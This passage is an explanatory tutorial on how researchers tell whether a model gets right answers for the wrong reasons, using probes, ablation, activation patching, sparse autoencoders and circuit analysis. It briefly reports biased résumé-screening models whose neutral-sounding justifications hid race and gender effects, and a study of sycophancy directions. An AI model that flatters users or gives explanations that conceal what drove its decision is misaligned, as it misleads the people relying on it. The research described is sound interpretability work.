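# Detecting right answers that a model reached for the wrong reasons

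## Why correct outputs can hide the wrong reasons

A machine-learning model can give correct answers for reasons that its designers would reject. Suppose a developer wants a model that reads a short professional biography and decides whether its subject is a professor or a nurse, but the only labeled examples available are biographies of male professors and female nurses. A model trained on them might learn to recognize the professions from mentions of lectures and journals or wards and patients, but it might just as well learn to tell "he" from "she", since either method gets every example right.

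*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on the internal workings of language models, trained a classifier to identify professions from a public collection of biographies, using data in which gender always matched the right answer. The classifier followed gender more closely than profession. Profession here is the *intended feature*, the property of the input that the designers want the model to base its answer on. Gender is a *spurious cue*, a property that goes with the right answer in the available data but that the model should not rely on. Data in which the two always point to the same answer are *ambiguous*. On ambiguous data, a perfect profession classifier and a perfect gender classifier are *behaviorally identical*, meaning that they give the same output on every input, so nobody can tell them apart by reading their answers.

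A model reaches an answer for a wrong or illegitimate reason when it relies on something that the task's specification excludes. The same property can be fine in one task and excluded in another. For example, a model can properly use sex to estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer, but not to screen job applicants. Calling a reason wrong does not imply that the model intended to cheat, since a classifier that relies on pronouns is just the product of a procedure for reducing errors. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) chose terms that don't imply intent in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* because they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation", the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's weights during training.

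### How training leaves the reason open

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. For each biography $x$, $p(x)$ is the profession and $g(x)$ is the gender, each coded as 0 or 1, and $y$ is the label. In the ambiguous set, $p(x) = g(x) = y$ for every biography, so a model that outputs $p(x)$ has the same loss on each example as a model that outputs $g(x)$. Adding more biographies of the same kind would not change that. As Fel and colleagues put it, two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training is concerned.

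The general name for this is *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the same source. Their simplest example is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ individually, so many pairs of values fit the early curve identically, yet their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

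The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the usual test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human scores about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men, and compared that with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, and a version's ordinary test score was almost no help in predicting it.

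When two rules fit the training data equally well, architecture and optimization favor one of them, regardless of which one the designers intended. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a small network on tiny colored images. Either of two rules could classify the images perfectly: whether the four corner pixels matched, or whether the three top-middle pixels all differed. The network learned the corner rule on every restart.

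In a worse case, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification, the cue carries information that the intended feature lacks, so the most accurate model has to use the cue, and low loss favors it. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Those doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show.

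### What test accuracy misses, and when a counterexample is enough

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test the model on a randomly chosen part of the data that was held out of training. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a spurious cue, because a random split leaves the same correlation in both the training and test data. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, gives this as the reason performance metrics have trouble exposing such dependencies.

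Ross and colleagues showed how high accuracy can hide a wrong reason by adding a small gray square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the shade alone identified the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 98% and 96% on the same kind of images without the squares. The drop is visible only because the researchers randomized the shades in the test set. If the test shades had followed the training rule, 99.6% would have looked like a slight improvement.

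In real benchmarks, the test questions can share the patterns that let a model answer correctly for the wrong reasons. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the patterns it had learned from the wording must have held in the test set too. *Mirage* also tested four frontier models on six other benchmarks without the images, and they kept 70–80% of their accuracy. This second result is weaker evidence that the models reach their usual answers for the wrong reasons, because a model that can guess without an image may still use the image when it has one.

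Often, though, a simple test can reveal the problem without a look inside the model: try inputs on which the cue and the intended feature disagree. A few biographies of female professors and male nurses would expose the biography classifier's reliance on gender. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on nine frontier models by digitally erasing lesions from medical images and asking the same question as before, such as whether there is a polyp. The models still reported 41% to 62% of the erased findings. Some of the erasing was imperfect. Two trainee physicians, reading the erased images blind, still called a finding present in 54.7% of their readings. In colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings supported the erasures, the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

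Tests of this kind can help narrow down which cue a model used. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would get 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the text-only score fell to exactly 20%, which suggests the model had been relying on familiar pairings of questions and options.

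Internal checks are useful when we can't collect labeled examples that separate the intended feature from the spurious one. Someone has to suspect that a model is relying on gender before they think to collect examples of female professors. Even then, the examples may not exist. If every scan with a certain diagnosis came from one hospital, no scan in the archive separates the diagnosis from the hospital. The hardest case is when the examples exist but nobody can label them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* raises this problem for language models trained on human feedback. On easy tasks, what an overseer approves of is also what is desirable. The two may differ on tasks too hard for the overseer to judge, and there the overseer can't supply the correct labels.

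### Why the reason matters if the answer is right

A model can give correct answers by relying on a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did well on scans from those hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

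Using a model can break the correlation it relies on. Ross and colleagues describe a model meant to prioritize care for pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did have lower risk in the records, because they had received better care from the start. A hospital that followed the model's advice and gave them lower priority would have taken away the care that made the prediction true.

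Other decisions are improper even though the correlation behind them is real and will last. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required its female employees to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the statistic, but in the *Manhart* case of 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court found the practice unlawful: "Even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify an individual whom it does not fit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* makes the same point about classifiers, arguing that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, even when they predict well.

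This problem now comes up in résumé screening. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, which worked in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written justifications sounded neutral throughout. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports advantages for the same groups, along with a penalty for disabled candidates. A reader can't detect these biases from a single recommendation to reject an applicant.

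### Two phrases and what they cover

The problem is much older than neural networks. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s, was picking up involuntary cues from the people questioning him. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that appeared to tell colors apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

A 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues did much to popularize the phrase "right for the right reasons" in machine learning. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalize well and conform to what experts know about the problem. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped a scattered set of failures under the term "shortcut learning". Some decision rules, they note, fail even on the training data, and others solve the training data but fail on fresh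 data from the same source. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only on data that differ systematically, where the intended solution still works. In their toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons and learned where in the picture each usually appeared, though shape or the number of white pixels would have worked equally well.

The two definitions cover slightly different cases. A shortcut, in the 2020 sense, must fail somewhere. The pension rule might never fail as a prediction about averages, so it would not count as a shortcut, but experts could still reject it under the 2017 definition, which appeals to their knowledge. Both definitions depend on human judgment. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". If the designers never decided whether a model may use a property, they will still have to decide after finding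 that it does.

### Three different questions

Asking whether a model is right for the right reasons can mean asking whether the model is sound, whether a particular output is sound, or which cue the model is using. People often confuse these questions and may mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Whether the model is sound depends on how it performs across a whole range of inputs. A collapse in accuracy at a new hospital is enough to show that it is unsound, even if nobody ever notices the metal token.

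A model that often relies on the wrong evidence may still reach some answers for the right reasons. For example, the biography classifier that relies on gender may correctly identify a profession from the job description when the text has no pronouns or names. Asadi and colleagues think models probably ignore the image in some cases and fields but not others, and they warn that neither accuracy scores nor the model's written reasoning would show when this happens.

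Anyone who wants to repair the model, or to decide whether it broke a rule, needs to know which cue it used. The text-only X-ray model's results proved that the benchmark's questions contain usable cues but did not identify them. Even knowing the cue doesn't show whether it changed a particular decision. If gender shifts a screener's interview rate by a few percentage points, most applicants would have had the same result regardless of gender.

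### Layers and activations

When we can't tell two models apart by their outputs, we have to examine the computation between input and output. A neural network does this computation in stages called *layers*. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces the output. The list a layer computes for a given input is the network's *activation* at that layer. (A language model splits its text into short pieces called tokens and has an activation for each token at each layer.) The part of the network up to a chosen layer computes the activation $z = f(x)$ from the input $x$, and the rest computes the output $s(z)$. Two biography classifiers can give the same output for every male professor and every female nurse even though their activations are very different. One classifier's activations might change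 with the pronouns and the other's with the job description.

Karvonen and Marks used models' activations to test whether race influenced the models' decisions about résumés. They found that a college affiliation on an otherwise anonymous résumé could bias some decisions, for example when they compared Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students, with Emory University. But a college's name also signals prestige and region, so swapping colleges cannot isolate the effect of race. They therefore averaged a model's activations over inputs that signaled one race, did the same for the other, and took the difference, which gives a direction in activation space. Then they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction and let the rest of the network run. This significantly reduced the gap between the colleges. Since the direction came from a separate set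 of synthetic examples with no connection to colleges, this is decent evidence that the models had been relying partly on race. The intervention matters because a model can encode a property in its activations without relying on it.

Access to activations does not by itself resolve the ambiguity. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data include only male doctors and no men with other jobs. One neuron, a single number in an activation, makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. On those data, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, so it is as ambiguous as the model's behavior. To find out which, someone has to run the model on a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man with another job, and watch the neuron. That sentence has to come from outside the ambiguous data,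 but it does not need to come with a correct answer.

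## Testing whether a model uses a cue or only represents it

Trying the extra sentences can show which part of a model's activation follows gender and which follows profession, but not what the rest of the network does with either part. Two invented models, small enough to work out by hand, show what different tests can tell us about that.

In both models, the activation for a biography consists of two numbers, $s$ and $c$. $s$ encodes the intended feature, which is +1 if the job description fits a professor and −1 if it fits a nurse. $c$ encodes the spurious cue, which is +1 for male pronouns and −1 for female ones. The rest of the network combines $s$ and $c$ into a single output, which means "professor" if it is positive.

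$$\text{Model A: } 0.4s + 1.6c \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } 1.6s + 0.4c$$

On ambiguous data, $s = c$, so both models output +2 for every professor and −2 for every nurse. But Model A would misclassify a female professor, with an output of $0.4 - 1.6 = -1.2$, while Model B would classify her correctly, with an output of +1.2.

Both models *encode* gender, since anyone can read it from $c$. A model *relies on* a property if changing that property inside the model changes the output. Both models rely on gender to some degree, but only Model A relies on it enough to get answers wrong.

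### What a probe can establish

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. For example, they might collect activations on many biographies, without changing the model, and train a probe to predict each subject's gender from them. If the probe does well on new biographies, the model encodes something that correlates with gender.

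On ambiguous data, where profession ($s$) and gender ($c$) always match, a probe trained to predict gender may be using profession instead. A simple probe for the two models computes $w_s s + w_c c$ and predicts "male" when the result is positive. Since $s = c$, the result is always $(w_s + w_c)c$, so only the sum of the weights matters. A probe with weights (0, 1) uses gender and one with weights (1, 0) uses profession, but both score 100% at predicting gender. The probe is itself a classifier trained on ambiguous data, so it has the same problem it was supposed to solve, and its accuracy doesn't show which cue it uses.

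Adding female professors and male nurses to the probe's training data would fix this by making the probe read only $c$. But it would read $c$ equally well from Model A and Model B. The two models have the same activations at this layer and differ only in what they compute after it, so no probe on this layer can tell them apart.

Real networks encode a lot of information that their task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks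 started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, probe accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task similar to the biography problem. A network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. In one version, the researchers inserted an extra letter into both strings exactly when the answer was yes, which made it a perfect spurious cue. In another version, they inserted it at random. Probes detected the extra letter well above chance in both versions, so a successful probe is no evidence that the network used the cue. The researchers conclude that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If no probe can find gender in an activation, later layers probably can't use it either, at least not in the form the probes were designed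 to detect.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe can read by deleting that information and checking how the model's predictions changed. They trained a probe on the activations of the language model BERT, removed the directions the probe had used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe of that kind could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

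Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% for phrase starts and 94.3% for phrase ends. Removing basic part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with a property's importance to BERT's predictions.

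The phrase-boundary result needs some care, though, because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in layers before the deletion, which the test can't detect because it only measures effects after that point.

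Probes can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that classified movie reviews as positive or negative better than chance using a BERT with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and taking a finding seriously only if it goes beyond what the copy produces.

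### Removing a value and swapping it

*Ablation* means removing a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes. *Patching* means replacing an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Here is what each does to a male professor, with $s = c = +1$:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +2 | +2 |
| $c$ set to 0 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| $c$ swapped to −1 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
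| Change caused by the swap | −3.2 | −0.8 |

Setting $c$ to zero leaves both models with the right answer. Someone who checked only accuracy after ablating gender would find 100% for both, and might wrongly conclude that Model A doesn't rely on gender. Ablation removes the evidence from gender without adding contrary evidence, so Model A's weak use of profession is enough to produce the right answer. The size of the output does show the difference, because it falls by 1.6 in Model A and by 0.4 in Model B. Swapping $c$ shows it more clearly, because Model A's answer flips.

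The replacement value of −1 can come from the biography of any female nurse, and the ambiguous data contain many of these. Patching therefore puts the later layers in the state that a female professor's biography would produce, so the researcher doesn't need to find one. The researcher does need to know which part of the activation is $c$. Copying the whole activation from the nurse's biography would change $s$ too, and both models would output −2, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

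The number in the last row of the table is the *indirect effect*. *Sparse Feature Circuits* defines it for any internal part $a$ and any output measure $m$:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the original input, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value the part takes on the other input, and "do" means the researcher sets the part to that value and runs the rest of the network. For a language model, $m$ is often the difference between the log probabilities of two possible next words.

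### Estimating many effects at once

A real network has far too many parts to patch one by one, since every patch requires running the model again. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a part changes by a tiny amount, and multiplies it by the size of the actual change:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

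This takes two runs of the model and one backward pass, however many parts there are. In Model A, the gradient with respect to $c$ is 1.6 and the change is −2, so their product is −3.2, which is the exact answer.

The estimate is exact because Model A is linear. Suppose instead that its output goes through tanh, which squeezes large values toward 1 or −1. The output for the male professor is now $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, and swapping $c$ changes it to $\tanh(-1.2) = -0.83$, so the true indirect effect is −1.80. Attribution patching gives only −0.23, because it estimates the effect of the whole swap from the slope at 2, where the curve is almost flat and a small change in gender barely affects the output.

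A more expensive version, based on a technique called integrated gradients, averages the gradient over $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\Big) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \Big\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big\}$$

With $N = 10$, the estimate for the tanh example is −1.83, close to the true −1.80. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also uses ten points. It reports that plain attribution patching was accurate for most parts of a small language model but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. An estimate based on a single gradient can therefore understate a model's sensitivity to a cue.

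### Finding the parts to patch

The invented models keep $s$ and $c$ in separate slots, while real neurons usually mix several properties. If two neurons instead held $h_1 = s + c$ and $h_2 = s - c$, Model A would compute $h_1 - 0.6h_2$ and Model B would compute $h_1 + 0.6h_2$, which give the same outputs as before. On ambiguous data, $h_2$ is always zero. Replacing $h_1$ with its value for a nurse gives an output of −2 in both models, and replacing $h_2$ changes nothing in either, so patching these neurons one at a time with ambiguous data can't distinguish the models. The difference appears only when a researcher changes both neurons together along the direction that represents gender.

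Researchers often look for such directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of many. For an activation $x$, the rewriting is:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called an *SAE feature*, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength for this input. $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. Training keeps the error small while penalizing the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero for any one input. The SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* had 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers, and crowdworkers rated the features easier to interpret than neurons.

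The error in those SAEs accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Dropping it from the analysis would hide any use of gender that the SAEs failed to capture. *Sparse Feature Circuits* therefore keeps the error as a separate part of the model and measures its indirect effect too. A large effect suggests that the named features leave out part of what produces the model's output.

### Assembling and scoring a circuit

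A *circuit* is a small set of internal parts and connections that researchers propose to explain a behavior. To build one, they estimate the indirect effect of every SAE feature and error term, average it over many examples, and keep the parts whose effect, positive or negative, is larger in size than a chosen threshold. They then do the same for the connections. With a threshold of 1, Model A's circuit would contain only $c$ and Model B's only $s$, each with an effect of −3.2.

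*Circuit faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average performance with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ is the average for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the average for a model with every part set to its average value. The ideal faithfulness is 1. For the biography models, $m$ is the output with its sign reversed for nurses, so that higher is always better. The full Model A scores 2, and it scores 0 with both parts ablated. With only $c$ intact it scores 1.6, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8.

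*Completeness* measures whether the circuit has left anything out. *Sparse Feature Circuits* computes it as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should ideally be 0. In Model A the leftover part is $s$, with a score of 0.4 and a faithfulness of 0.2, so the circuit has missed a fifth of the behavior. In Model B the figures for $s$ and $c$ are swapped, so faithfulness distinguishes the two models even on ambiguous data, provided someone has already identified which part is $s$ and which is $c$.

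The choice of threshold matters a great deal. One circuit for a grammar task had 86 parts, few enough to label by hand, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the ratio can also be far from its ideal value of 1 on individual examples. On one sentence, a circuit with 31 connections missed that value by 0.27, and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They attribute such extremes mainly to sentences on which the full model's output hardly changes, so that the formula divides by a number close to zero.

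### Several circuits for one behavior

If we judge a circuit only by whether it gives the right answers, more than one circuit in the biography models will pass. Model A gets every ambiguous example right with only $c$ intact, and it does the same with only $s$ intact, since 0.4 is still positive. One researcher could report that the model uses gender and another that it uses profession, each based on a circuit with perfect accuracy.

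*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how common it is for several circuits to explain the same behavior, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 different circuits that each did this perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 different ways on average. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

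These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they think the burden of proof is on anyone who believes the problem goes away at scale. Their results suggest that spare capacity is part of the cause. When they trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

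One reply they discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what the model will do and how to change it. This seems right for our purposes. To learn whether Model A relies on gender, we need the effect of changing gender, and that effect is −3.2 no matter how many circuits could give the right answers. Many of the rival circuits also arise from a lenient standard. Accuracy scores both $c$ and $s$ at 100%, while faithfulness scores $c$ at 0.8 and $s$ at 0.2.

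Finding no effect from ablating one part of a model is weak evidence that the model ignores a cue, because the model may store the cue in more than one place. Suppose a model stores gender in two places, and a later layer uses one copy when the other is missing. Ablating either copy alone would change nothing, so the model would pass the test even though it relies completely on gender. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and recommends more targeted interventions, such as changing several parts together.

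### Patching that activates dormant pathways

Patching can also make a model appear to use something that it normally doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the three hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Although $h_1$ varies with the input, it has no connection to the output. $h_2$ is connected to the output but *dormant*, meaning that it never varies on normal inputs, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

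Now suppose we patch along a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, copying from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the activation $a$ to $a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)v$, where $a'$ is the activation for the other input. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output that an input of 5 would give, even though the patch left $h_3$ unchanged. The patch used the difference in $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally dormant.

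The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Makelov and his co-authors gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store, John then hands some milk to someone, and the missing last word should be "Mary". They used an optimizer to search one layer for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along the direction they found cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the entire layer increased that preference by 8%, so this layer probably doesn't normally supply the information. When they removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores, the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction they found in the model's main stream of activations, the same change reduced the effect much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

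Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the copying network and found that $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees does the copying, also fails. With the ignored part removed, patching $h_3$ from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8. They also note that patching the suspect direction in GPT-2 flipped at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and his co-authors had already argued that the change in preference is the better measure, because several parts of a network often share a job and no single one can flip the answer alone.

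The reply shows that this check can't be the only test of a direction. But it doesn't explain away the contrast between the one direction and the whole layer, and patching the whole layer for comparison takes little compute. The dispute matters for spurious cues because on ambiguous data a useful patch has to create an unfamiliar state. In the version of the biography models with mixed neurons, $h_2$ is zero for every male professor and female nurse, and swapping the gender of a male professor sets it to 2. This makes it a dormant pathway by the definition above. But the biography of a real female professor would also set $h_2$ to 2, so we want to know what the model does in that state. For a direction that an optimizer has found, there may be no real input that produces the patched state. Running some unlabeled biographies through the model and looking for activations like the patched one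 would help show whether real inputs produce it.

### SAE features depend on what the SAE has seen

An SAE can only find directions that its training data reveal. On ambiguous biographies, the activation $(s, c)$ is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both points lie on one line, so the SAE can reconstruct them perfectly with a single direction, without separating gender from profession. Patching along that direction would change both features and give −2 in both models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, states the general rule that if two features always occur together in the activations, training an SAE to reconstruct those activations can't reliably separate the features without further assumptions.

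Lee and colleagues raise the same worry about gender and profession and warn that an edit based on such a feature might fail on text where the correlation no longer holds. They cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in a model's activations on chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large SAEs on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights, but they shared just 30% of their features. An older SAE design was more consistent than the newer one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as the complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

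If a feature responds to female pronouns and patching it changes the model's answers, the model is sensitive to that direction, even if another SAE would have found different features. But the results do undermine the inference that a model doesn't rely on gender if an SAE finds no gender feature. The SAE doesn't need labeled biographies. It can learn from any large body of text in which women are sometimes professors, which is far easier to find than labeled examples for the task.

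### Labels based on the strongest examples

Someone still has to decide what each feature or neuron represents, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In the biography models, this method would miss the difference between A and B, because male professors produce the highest output in both, at +2. The models differ at the next-highest output, +1.2, which Model A gives for male nurses and Model B gives for female professors.

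*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) reports this pattern in an image classifier trained to recognize squares, ovals and hearts. In the training images, position predicted the shape about 60% of the time, and squares tended to be on the left. The six images that most strongly activated the output for "square" were all large squares, and their positions showed no bias. Among six images from the middle of the range, where the output was near zero, three were other shapes on the left. A researcher who saw only the top six would have labeled the output "square" without noticing its association with position.

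Six images are more an illustration than a measurement, and the cue did not hurt this classifier, which scored slightly better on unbiased test images than one trained without the cue. Looking at examples from the whole range of activation is still an easy remedy, but it requires mixed examples, because a purely ambiguous collection has nothing between +2 and −2.

### Whether the results repeat

Someone who reports that a model uses a certain circuit should be able to find it again. Researchers usually compare the circuits from two searches by their *overlap*, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew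 the examples at random from the same dataset and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Some changes to the method's settings lowered the overlap much further. On one task, changing both how the method combined scores and what it used as replacement values produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09.

Approximation causes part of the instability. When they computed exact indirect effects for GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect typically varied across examples by about half its average. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the variation often exceeded the average. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 random redraws. They also note that instability doesn't prove that several equally good circuits exist, since some of it may be noise that better methods could remove.

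Wu, Tonin and Cevher changed the integrated-gradients method to weight each gradient by how much the part of the model changes over that step. When they drew new examples, their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method. Other recent work reports much higher overlap. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how language models distinguish living from nonliving things, found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three runs with different examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average of 0.973 for image classifiers over 40 runs, but those runs differed only in the procedure's random choices, which is a less demanding test than drawing new data.

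Circuits with different connections can also yield nearly the same direction for changing a model's behavior. *CircuitSteer* (2026) traces circuits of SAE features in the open model Gemma-2-2B and combines the features into such directions. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, two runs with different examples shared only 58% of their connections, but the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical. If this holds more widely, the direction that represents a cue may be easier to reproduce than the list of parts that carry it, though two runs on one model are weak evidence.

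Better scoring did not remove the dependence on wording. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared GPT-2 Small's circuits for matching a verb to its subject in individual sentences, the sentence templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. This seems to conflict with the 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but that figure comes from circuits averaged over whole datasets, and the verb task was not paraphrased. In one case, Wu, Tonin and Cevher took a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, and the model shifted toward singular verbs. A finding that a model does not rely on gender in biographies written to one template may therefore not hold for biographies written to another.

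## What internal checks found in syntax

English grammar is a good place to try these tests on real models because linguists can state exactly which property of a sentence should determine the answer. A present-tense verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb must match "key" even though "cabinets" is closer. "Cabinets" is an *attractor*, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number to the subject. The intended feature is the number of the subject, and the most obvious spurious cue is the number of the noun nearest the verb.

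### Why the nearest noun is usually right

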